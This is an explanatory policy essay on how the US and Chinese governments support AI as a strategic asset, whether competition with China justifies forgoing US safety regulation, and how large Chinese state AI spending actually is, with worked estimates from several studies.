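# State Investment in AI by the United States and China, and the Case for Regulating AI at Home

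## How AI came to be treated as a strategic national asset

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as writing, translating, programming and recognising images. Private companies in the United States and China build most of the leading systems, and both governments help them. Each government treats AI as a national asset, meaning a technology it sees as a source of national power and therefore funds, protects or steers. American legislators also have to decide whether to subject the same companies to safety regulation, meaning binding duties on AI developers to prevent serious harm. Opponents of such duties make the competition argument, which is that the duties would benefit a rival state, in practice China.

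### What makes a technology a national asset

Officials who call a technology strategic usually cite its military use, its economic importance or its dependence on scarce inputs, and all three apply to AI.

Armed forces want AI for reconnaissance, logistics and command. In its 2017 national AI plan, China's State Council (the country's cabinet) called for AI that supports command decisions and defence equipment, and for civilian laboratories and the military to share research with each other (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes.

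The economic case rests on breadth. Economists class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity: it can change how a great many industries work.

Developers train and run AI models on advanced chips, and few firms make those chips or the machines that print them. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), describes a mutual dependence. The Dutch firm ASML withholds its high-end lithography machines from Chinese buyers, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel may not export their most advanced chips to China, while China controls many of the raw materials that chipmakers need. The worry about relying on foreign supplies predates chips. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives, but a British blockade cut it off from Chile, which produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply.

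Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, turned these intuitions into a test:

strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the firm or military branch making the decision, which leads that firm or branch to invest too little or take too much risk if left alone. Rivalry (called "nationalization" in the paper) is the degree to which one nation captures the effect at the expense of others. The three factors are multiplied, so an asset that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall. Machine guns matter to every army, but they score zero on externality because most nations can easily build or buy them. A new brewing method might shut out latecomers, but it lacks importance because beer does not affect the balance of power. The international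 fusion project ITER has enormous barriers to entry, but it lacks rivalry because its gains will spread across 35 participating nations.

Ding and Dafoe distinguish three ways in which the externality can arise.

| Logic | Why private decisions fall short | Historical example | Form in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Early leaders build up advantages that latecomers cannot afford to match | Aircraft engines since 1945 | Platforms whose users supply data, which improves the models, which attracts more users |
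| Infrastructure | Benefits spread so widely that the inventor captures little of them | Railways, 1850–1890 | A general-purpose technology for the whole economy |
| Dependency | A few suppliers could cut off something that has no substitute | Nitrates, 1914–1918 | Advanced chips and the tools that make them |

An ordinary industry, such as real estate or high-end fashion, fails at least one part of the test for a strategic asset, and the state can mostly leave it to the market. A government regulates a public utility, such as a water company, because households cannot switch to another supplier. Its aim is fair prices and universal supply at home, not an advantage over a rival country. Electricity has been both a strategic asset and a public utility. Ding and Dafoe date its strategic importance for the great powers to roughly 1890–1920, and today most people know it as a utility. A technology's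 strategic status therefore depends on the period and the rivalry between countries, and a technology can lose that status.

In 2020, Ding and Dafoe thought the infrastructure logic was the most central for AI and complained that dependency was drawing a disproportionate share of the attention. They wrote that if AI follows earlier general-purpose technologies, its effective spread will take decades and many complementary inventions. A different view has since taken hold in Washington. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues that racing is dangerous, describes the belief that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks) could attain global dominance. This belief takes the cumulative logic to its extreme. A few months'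 delay at the frontier matters little if AI resembles the railways, where a country gains by laying track everywhere, but could be decisive if the winner takes everything.

Governments also misjudge which goods are strategic. In 1986 the US government declared the whole machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Many standard machine tools came from several countries and posed no strategic risk, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain who were reducing the dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, defence planners overlooked a rayon fibre essential to missiles and rockets until its only producer, an apparel company named Avtex, announced in 1988 that it was closing. Ding and Dafoe warn against moving straight from calling something strategic to adopting an industrial policy for it. The same caution seems right for safety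 rules, since governments have long regarded nuclear power as strategic and still license every reactor.

### How a state supports an industry

State support, in the broad sense, covers all public help to AI. The main instruments work as follows.

- A research grant pays a university, laboratory or firm for a piece of research, and the state expects no repayment. Governments can also pay by results, with a prize or a subsidy after the work succeeds.
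- With equity, the state buys a share of a company and stands to gain or lose with it. The Chinese version is often a guidance fund, a state-backed investment fund that puts public money, and private money raised alongside it, into favoured industries. Investors promise money to such a fund first (committed capital) and hand it over later, if at all (paid-in capital).
- A subsidised loan carries a lower interest rate than the market would charge, because a state bank makes it or the treasury guarantees it. The subsidy is the interest saved, which is much smaller than the loan.
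- Through procurement the government becomes a customer. A large, dependable order lets a firm invest before private buyers appear.
- Tax relief lets a firm keep money that it would otherwise owe. China allows companies an "additional deduction" for research. If the extra deduction were 100 percent, a firm spending 1 million yuan on research would take 2 million off its taxable profit.
- Cheap land, power and computing lower the cost of data centres or of using them. A local government may sell land below its value, for instance, or the state may build a computing centre and rent out its capacity at a discount.

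One reason estimates of state support differ so much is that grants appear as lines in a budget, while cheap electricity and soft loans usually do not.

Export controls legally limit the sale or rental of advanced chips, and the sale of the tools that make them, to foreign buyers. They belong to the "protects" part of the definition, but they can also work against the other parts. American firms held around half of the world market for chipmaking equipment when Ding and Dafoe wrote. Denying that equipment to China exploits its dependence on American suppliers, but those firms also lose sales that sustain their lead, and European or Japanese competitors can pick up those sales.

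### How strict a safety rule can be

"Regulating AI" may mean anything from a web page to a shutdown order. In rough order of strictness, a law can impose or create:

1. Disclosure. The developer publishes facts about its models, or files them with an authority: which dangers it tests for, what safeguards it uses.
2. Incident reporting. The developer tells an authority, within a set time, when something has gone seriously wrong, such as the theft of a model.
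3. Outside audit. An independent party checks whether the developer did what it claimed, for which it needs access to records and perhaps to the model.
4. Testing before release. The developer must run certain tests before launch. Some rules of this type demand only the tests; others also forbid the release of a model that fails.
5. Licensing. Nobody may train or release a model above some threshold without prior permission, so the developer has to make its case first, as a drug company does before it sells a medicine.
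6. Power to halt. An authority can order a developer to stop training a model or to withdraw one already in use.

The order is only rough. A power to halt that an agency may use only in an emergency could burden a company less from day to day than a slow licensing office, and much depends on the penalties and on which companies the law covers. The bigger difference is who decides whether to release a model. Disclosure, incident reporting and audit leave that decision with the company. Licensing and the power to halt give the state the decision or a veto over it, and a pre-release test does so only if failure blocks the launch. An argument that licensing would make America lose its lead over China may therefore be sound without applying to incident reporting.

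### What the two governments asked for

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It called AI a "strategic technology" and a new focus of international competition. China was to keep pace with the advanced world by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. These are targets for the size of the industry, not for public spending. The State Council listed fiscal funding, tax incentives, supercomputing centres and the use of public money to draw in private capital as forms of support, while leaving the choice of technical route to companies. It openly acknowledged weaknesses, including in high-end chips. It also wanted a first set of AI laws and a capacity for security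 assessment by 2025, with supervision of algorithms from design to use.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to Ding and Dafoe, the commission's first report already favoured export controls to protect the American advantage in AI hardware. In March 2020 the commission recommended public funding for a national AI research infrastructure, in the name of "democratizing" access. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) criticizes that proposal on the grounds that technology executives led the commission and the money would go to research that suited their industry. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They asked Congress to double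 federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and they wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another advisory body of Congress, went further in 2024. It recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The analogy implies that the pursuit of AGI, unlike the building of railways, has a finish line, and that whoever crosses it first gains something the others cannot soon match.

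President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025. It made "global AI dominance" the stated aim of policy. Trump told officials to find and undo any measures taken under President Biden's 2023 AI order that stood in the way of this aim. Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. In it, the White House asked agencies to identify rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding AI-related funding. It also wanted faster permits for data centres and power supply, and exports of American AI to allies. The plan had a federal centre evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose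 models of their time) for national security risks, but it presented regulation mainly as an obstacle, in keeping with the administration's promise, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

China's next major document, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), came a month later and focused more on using AI than on inventing it. Usually called "AI Plus", it set targets for new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The State Council asked for more fiscal support, "patient capital", government procurement and cheap, widely available computing. In the same numbered point, it asked for progress on AI legislation and better systems of security assessment and filing, and in the next,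 for risk warning and emergency response. Beijing therefore combined support with supervision, at least on paper, while the White House had treated the two as opposed.

China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) explains that ministries derive their own industrial, trade and science policies from the priorities such a plan sets. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this is the first plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The text reflects those restrictions. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, it promises "unconventional measures" for integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other weak links in supply chains. The next section lists AI among the strategic frontiers,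 with quantum technology and biotechnology. The plan calls for a larger tax deduction for research, a role for the national venture capital guidance fund, more state purchasing of home-grown products, and feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. It mentions general AI in half a sentence, on "actively exploring pathways" towards it, in a passage about algorithms.

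## The argument against regulation, premise by premise

The competition argument starts from the premise that a law passed in Washington or Sacramento binds American developers but does little to their Chinese rivals, who gain any time the Americans lose to it. David Sacks, who became President Trump's "AI czar", defended the repeal of Biden's AI order on this ground in January 2025. In a post, he wrote that the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)" The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes the post in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the fullest critique of the argument so far.

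### The case its advocates make

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told heads of state and company chiefs that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (Dmitracova, *Excessive regulation could ‘kill’ AI industry, JD Vance tells government leaders*). He had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to Nover (2025) in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military, intelligence and propaganda purposes. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", the principle that a company may launch a product without prior approval. That principle rules out licensing, but it still allows rules that require incident reporting or disclosure.

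A month later OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, answered the White House's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. It said that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and that the Chinese state could quickly marshal data, energy, talent and money. It wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

The Senate Commerce Committee took up the same theme in May 2025 at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), its chairman, Ted Cruz, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He cited the 1990s, when Congress deregulated telecommunications and barred new internet taxes while Europe regulated more heavily. The American economy was level with Europe's in 1993 and is now more than 50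 percent larger. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Cruz himself credited the growth to both technology and shale, and internet law did nothing for shale. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the senators that the United States was ahead by "not a huge amount of time", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

By 2026, advocates of this argument were putting numbers on the risk. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left the White House, warned in June that overregulation could lose America its lead of six to nine months. *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (The Standard, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in August that even a one-month delay could add "significant risk to American leadership". On Sacks's figures, one month would be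 between a ninth and a sixth of the lead.

Together, these texts make a serious case against regulation. The industry is young enough for rules to change who leads it, America's lead is short, and China can move resources faster. If China gets ahead, it decides how the most powerful systems are used, and American safety rules won't protect anyone from those systems. So a rule that seems to do little harm when judged on its own might do serious harm by helping China take the lead.

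### How much regulation the argument rules out

People draw conclusions of very different strength from this case.

The mildest premise is that government should avoid useless burdens. Altman asked at the hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*), and Democrats say similar things. This is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't depend on China, because a duty that costs money and prevents no harm would be a bad idea even without a foreign competitor. The difficulty is in showing that a given duty is useless.

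A stronger conclusion is that Congress should replace differing state laws with one light federal standard. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states by March 2025 and called them a patchwork that could undermine American leadership. Accepting this conclusion doesn't require believing that safety rules are bad, only that many inconsistent ones cost more than a single good one. But legislators have to look at what would replace the state laws. OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate with a federal office on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and in return get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. Such preemption (a federal law's power to displace state laws) would leave participating companies with no binding duties on frontier model security from either level of government, so I would not call the proposal a standard, and a bill's sponsor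 shouldn't either.

The strongest conclusion is that there should be no binding safety rules until the lead is secure, or, as Abiri puts it, "win first, tidy up later". Few politicians say this outright, and fewer still say when the lead would count as secure. Cruz came close when he said that the country could not let even "supposedly benign" regulation choke innovation and called standards a "code word for regulation", according to the privacy association IAPP's *A view from DC*. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an end point in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). He wrote that once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, it should offer China a deal that includes safety norms.

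Speakers shift between these positions, sometimes within an hour. Altman wanted sensible regulation, but he also told the senators that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". The industry witnesses also disagreed with one another. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether they needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to support the development of standards. The witnesses from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes, and Altman said that it wasn't needed but could help, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). Asking a witness about a specific duty gets a more useful answer than asking about "regulation".

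### From Chinese spending to American law

Advocates often mention Chinese state investment as if its relevance were obvious. It could matter in three ways, and each calls for different evidence.

One premise is that China's spending shows it intends to win. Cruz told the hearing that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and is investing heavily, and the State Council did set that goal in 2017. But a government can intend to win and still fail, and a legislator can't judge from intent alone what burden an American rule would impose. China's intent is at least as good a reason for rules against the theft of models as it is for having no rules.

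Another is that the spending gets China to better models sooner, so each month lost at home matters more. Electricity is the clearest example. In a second filing, from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States added 51. Zuckerberg also called the difficulty of building infrastructure a marked American disadvantage, according to *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The direct remedy for the electricity gap is to build power stations. Speed is a reason to drop a safety rule only if the rule itself causes a significant delay.

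The last premise is that Chinese state spending tilts the market, so lighter rules at home are fair compensation. OpenAI called DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had drawn wide attention that January, "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It added that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. This point has some merit, since an American state may find no company within reach to fine if anyone can download a Chinese model for free. Yet lighter safety rules are an odd form of compensation, because they put the burden on whoever is hurt in an accident instead of spreading it across taxpayers, as a subsidy does. And since nobody sets the relief by the size of the Chinese subsidy, there is no way to tell when it has made up the difference.

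| Route | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | China directs money and scarce chips to frontier models, even at the expense of other aims | Most of the money goes to adoption, factories and local industry |
| Speed | Developers with state support catch up faster than those without it | Funds go to waste, computing centres stand idle, or progress depends on chips that money cannot buy |
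| Compensation | Chinese developers get much more help than American ones, and American rules cost a comparable amount but miss Chinese products | American support is as large or larger, compliance is cheap beside the subsidy, or the rules also reach Chinese sellers |

### What has to be true for speed to beat safety

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, challenges the strongest version of the argument against regulation, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." This is the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He accepts the goal of national security but argues that deregulation would serve it only if three assumptions all hold: the lead lasts, the rules slow developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

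A rough inequality shows how the assumptions fit together:

months of delay × security value of a month's lead > harm that the rule prevents

If a rule causes no delay, the left side is zero however valuable the lead is. If the lead soon disappears or brings new dangers, each month of it is worth little. The Regulation Sacrifice is the claim that the inequality holds for every safety rule. An opponent of a particular bill needs to show only that it holds for that bill, which is much easier.

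**The durable lead.** Those who expect the lead to last point to the cost of data centres, export controls on chips, and the difficulty customers would have in switching platforms. Abiri replies that AI spreads too easily for a lead to last. Developers publish models openly, researchers change employers and countries, people steal or leak secrets, and falling costs let followers repeat a result with far fewer resources. He cites a ranking based on users' votes in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 to 1.7 percent between January 2024 and February 2025. But the ranking doesn't measure how many months China is behind, and a country that quickly repeats another's results is still behind.

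The best reply to Abiri is that the future may not resemble those thirteen months. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research. Progress would then depend on the quality of the systems a country already has, so the leader would improve faster than its rivals and a small gap would widen. Data on how quickly rivals caught up while humans did the research cannot refute this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who challenges the arms-race story in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concedes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote that such a phase change is plausible. But the scenario in which a month's lead matters most is also the one in which a safety failure would do the most harm. The doctrine assumes that the winner can keep control of a system far more capable than its makers, and without that control, the rapid progress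 it predicts would lead to catastrophe.

**The burden of regulation.** Opponents of regulation say it slows AI development in three ways: compliance takes money from research, reviews postpone launches, and talent and capital move to more lenient countries. Abiri responds mostly with examples from other industries, one of which also supports his opponents. After Congress reformed drug regulation, the Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. This shows that a well-funded regulator with fixed deadlines can work faster, but also that a good regulator can take longer to review one product than the entire AI lead that Sacks claims. An AI licence that took ten months would be a serious handicap. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm and concludes that how a government regulates matters more than whether it does.

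**The gain in security.** Cruz said that losing the race would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. This premise rests on an old idea in the study of war, which Abiri traces to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, that a much stronger state keeps the peace because nobody sensible attacks it. Abiri objects that speed without safeguards also produces dangers, from cyberattacks to biological weapons to systems that nobody controls, and that adversaries acquire the same capabilities months later. He allows that sacrificing safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as breakthroughs in defence. The disagreement is therefore partly about what a country would do with its lead. An advocate who would use the extra months to secure critical infrastructure has a better case than one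 who treats being ahead as enough.

Of the three versions of the argument, only "no binding rules yet" depends on all of these assumptions. The case for a single federal standard depends only on the claim that differing state laws cost more than one law would, and the case against useless burdens depends on none of them.

### Who gains from the argument

Abiri thinks the argument survives because it suits powerful people, since companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. He cites Ó hÉigeartaigh among others in support. The record gives some grounds for suspicion. In 2018, before chatbots were an issue, Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate appearance already included an argument against using competition law to break up Facebook, on the grounds that this would strengthen Chinese companies. Altman welcomed regulation before the Senate in 2023 and resisted it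 in 2025, when his company had more to lose, although by then a new administration had also taken office and DeepSeek had appeared.

Leach studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, where most of the testimony came from the technology industry, and found a contradiction. Witnesses presented AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that strict rules might stall it. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that the genie was out of the bottle and the algorithms were available to all, but he also urged them to preserve the American lead. These positions can be consistent if the lead rests on chips, which Nvidia sells, but a lead in software is harder to defend if everyone has the algorithms.

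Companies also invoke China to support conflicting policies. Zuckerberg wants Washington to relax its stance on distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, as Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do this to American models. Both want to beat China. Meta, which has been trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, would benefit from a looser stance on distillation. The Standard notes that flexible rules for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would help Meta compete with both companies.

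A company that would profit from a weaker law may still be right that the law is harmful, and it often knows the costs better than anyone else. Critics have interests too, in grants, reputations and readers. Motive can explain why people keep repeating a bad argument, but only after someone has shown on other grounds that the argument is bad.

A speaker's interest should affect how much a legislator takes on trust. Anyone can check OpenAI's figures for Chinese power capacity against other sources, so it hardly matters who cited them first. But Altman's "disastrous" and Zuckerberg's month are predictions about their own companies' operations, where outsiders see least and the speaker has most at stake. A legislator can ask for the reasoning and figures behind them: which test causes the delay, how many staff it needs, and whether the company already runs it voluntarily.

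## Counting Chinese state support and what it achieves

Chinese budgets have no separate line for AI, so analysts estimate what the state spends on it. Their estimates for a single year range from $138 million (in 2018) to $56 billion (in 2025). Spending grew between those years, but much of the gap comes from what each analyst chose to count.

### How to read a headline figure

In 2018 the city government of Tianjin announced a $15 billion fund for the AI industry. Americans compared it with federal spending on AI research and concluded that their own government was far behind. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) considered that comparison misleading in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). The $15 billion did not appear to be a yearly sum, a research budget, central government money or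 money that had actually been paid out.

Those objections work as questions about any large number:

- Who pays? The central government may put in a tenth of a fund and leave the rest to cities, state-owned firms, banks and private investors.
- Has anyone paid yet? Many totals count committed capital, and even paid-in capital may not have reached a company.
- Over how many years? Many funds invest over as long as ten years, so comparing a fund's size with an annual budget can exaggerate it tenfold.
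- Is it for AI alone? Totals often take in chips, robots, biotechnology or the whole of high technology.
- Is it research or investment? A company that sells the state a stake may spend the money on a sales team instead of on research.

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces a widely repeated figure to its source. In July 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that "total spending" on AI systems in China would grow from $12 billion in 2017 to at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the money was public or for research, and she did not publish her method, but commentators repeated her estimate as government research spending. One article contrasted it with the $4 billion the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research.

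### Research spending in 2018

Acharya and Arnold made their own estimate from the Finance Ministry's accounts. In 2018 China's central and local governments spent 436.7 billion yuan on research and development of all kinds. The accounts don't show AI's share, so they estimated it from programmes whose projects they could examine. AI received 1 to 3 percent of the money in the main grant programme for basic research, and 3 to 10 percent in a group of programmes for applied research. They assumed the same shares held for the rest of the budget.

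For the military they had even less to go on. The ministry left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. They treated all of it as military, which they thought highly unlikely, then took about 60 percent of that as research and gave AI between 1 and 10 percent of the research. In billions of yuan, the whole estimate is roughly:

64.9 × 1–3% + 371.8 × 3–10% + 185 × 1–10% ≈ 13.5 to 57.5

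Acharya and Arnold estimated Chinese state spending on AI research at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. They had "very low certainty" in this range and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year.

Colvin and colleagues counted only money they could tie to AI projects in three central programmes. Their total of $138 million is a lower bound, because two of those programmes, the only ones that publish enough data to analyse in full, cover about a tenth of the $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research. The two teams also defined AI differently. Colvin and colleagues used the US federal budget's definition, which puts robotics and large-scale data analysis under other headings. Acharya and Arnold at CSET searched project descriptions for keywords, and their broader search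 included "smart" systems and robots. In the applied research programmes, Colvin and colleagues found $24 million for AI, while CSET's method gave $62 million to $267 million from a smaller pool of money.

Both counts are out of date because they predate ChatGPT and the boom that followed it. The Finance Ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan of science and technology spending in 2018, and the 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). That growth alone would raise CSET's range by about half. AI's share of the spending has probably risen too, but the budget doesn't show by how much.

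### Money that goes through funds

Guidance funds account for the largest announced sums, but Acharya and Arnold showed that far less may reach AI. In late 2018, 48 funds that could plausibly back AI had targets totaling $628 billion. Guidance funds had by then raised at most a third of what they had announced, which would give these 48 at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in 2018, which would be unusually fast, they paid out about $40 billion. Most of it would have gone to other technologies, and a generous guess at AI's share gives $2 billion to $8 billion. Colvin and colleagues put their upper limit at $6 billion.

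The best later count, *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), starts from the companies that received the money. It traces the investments of 1,863 government funds and finds that $184 billion reached 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages about $8 billion a year, with more in the later years because investment grew steadily from 2015. The paper defines an AI firm broadly, as any company whose registered line of business includes a keyword such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", and 1.4 million Chinese companies meet that definition. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the paper, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, wrongly says the money went to all 1.4 million.

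Beraja and colleagues also give a much larger figure, $912 billion for all sectors, which they describe in one place as money invested and in another as the funds' total capital. They put AI's share of investment at 23 percent, but the $184 billion for AI is only 20 percent of $912 billion. The $912 billion therefore probably includes capital that never reached an identifiable company.

*Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (August 2026), by Leia Wang, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites a total of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) for all guidance funds over two decades. The figure comes from a 2025 report by Zero2IPO, a Chinese data company. Wang writes that it could fund DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for two centuries. But she explains in a footnote that the total is committed capital and includes partnerships to build infrastructure.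 Without those partnerships it falls to 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

Wang also gives the sizes of two national funds closer to AI. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the "Big Fund", buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. It began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan, and the state renewed it with 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. In January 2025 two ministries set up a 60 billion yuan fund for AI, covering everything from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. Part of that money came from the Big Fund's 344 billion, so adding the two would count that part twice.

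The highest estimate for a single year comes from Bank of America, which forecast that China would invest 600 to 700 billion yuan in AI equipment and buildings in 2025 (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). It expected the government to pay "up to" 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of that. The bank counted telecom operators and special-purpose bonds separately, although the state owns the big operators and local governments issue the bonds.

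| Estimate | Whose money | Status | Period | Coverage | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.0–8.4 billion | Central and local government | Spent | 2018 | AI research, civilian and military | Acharya and Arnold, from Finance Ministry accounts and samples of projects |
| $138 million (lower bound) | Central government | Spent | 2018 | Civilian AI research in three programmes | Colvin and colleagues, mainly from official Chinese sources |
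| $184 billion | Government funds, including capital from state firms and banks | Invested | 2000–2023 | Firms with AI-related keywords | Beraja and colleagues, from company registers and two commercial databases |
| 7.7 trillion yuan | Governments and their co-investors | Committed | Two decades to the end of 2024 | All sectors, including infrastructure | Zero2IPO, cited by Wang |
| 138.7, 204 and 344 billion yuan | Chiefly the Finance Ministry and China Development Bank | Fund size | Phases from 2014, 2019 and 2024 | Chips | Wang |
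| 60 billion yuan | State, partly from the Big Fund | Fund size | From 2025 | The AI supply chain | Wang |
| Up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) | Government | Forecast | 2025 | AI equipment and buildings | Bank of America, reported by Tech Wire Asia |

The last row has the thinnest support, though it looks the most useful for the claim that China outspends the United States with public money, because it concerns AI, covers one year and is recent. Tech Wire Asia lists no budgets or programmes behind the 400 billion, and a forecast of "up to" that much doesn't show that anyone spent it. The other counts conflict with one another. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports that the Chinese investment bank CICC put all of China's AI spending, private and state, at $165 billion "in recent years", which is less than Beraja and colleagues found from government funds alone. CICC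 presumably used a shorter period or a narrower definition.

Some kinds of help don't appear in the table. Beraja and colleagues put government purchases of AI at $5.6 billion a year. Small technology companies owed 3.27 trillion yuan in loans at the end of 2024, according to China Banking News. If state policy lowered the interest rate on those loans by one percentage point, the subsidy would be about 33 billion yuan a year across all technology, not just AI.

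### A trillion yuan, worked through

In December 2025 China's planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and its Finance Ministry launched a national venture capital guidance fund. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) quotes a science ministry official who put the fund's "estimated total scale" at 1 trillion yuan, about $144 billion. Months before the launch, the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, issued a press release titled *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025). The title presents the trillion as China's own investment, but the text explains that the fund would attract the money from local governments and the private sector over 20 years.

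The state's own payment is much smaller. Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, reports that the government put in 100 billion yuan, and that the fund will invest for ten years and then take another ten to sell its stakes. The state's part is therefore about 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) a year while the fund is investing, or 5 billion a year over its whole life. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), on the central government's website, confirms the 20-year life and lists the sectors at launch: chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace, AI and energy. If AI received the 23 percent share that Beraja and colleagues found in older funds, the sum would be:

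100 billion yuan ÷ 10 years × 23% = 2.3 billion yuan a year

That is about $330 million, from a headline of $144 billion.

But this calculation can understate state support. Chinese officials call the remaining 900 billion "social capital", a term that includes money from state-owned companies and state-run banks, according to the translator's note in CSET's translation of a January 2025 policy by the General Office of the State Council (2025). Wang reports that state-owned capital made up 82 percent of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. If the fund reached its target with the same mix, about 840 billion of the trillion would be public in a broad sense, and AI's share would be some 19 billion yuan a year. Either 2.3 billion or 19 billion is defensible, depending on whether a state bank's investment counts as state support, but neither is close to a trillion.

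The fund may also fall short of the trillion. Acharya and Arnold warned that private co-investment in guidance funds "routinely" fails to appear. According to Wang's figures, funds other than infrastructure partnerships had commitments for 62 percent of their targets by the end of 2024.

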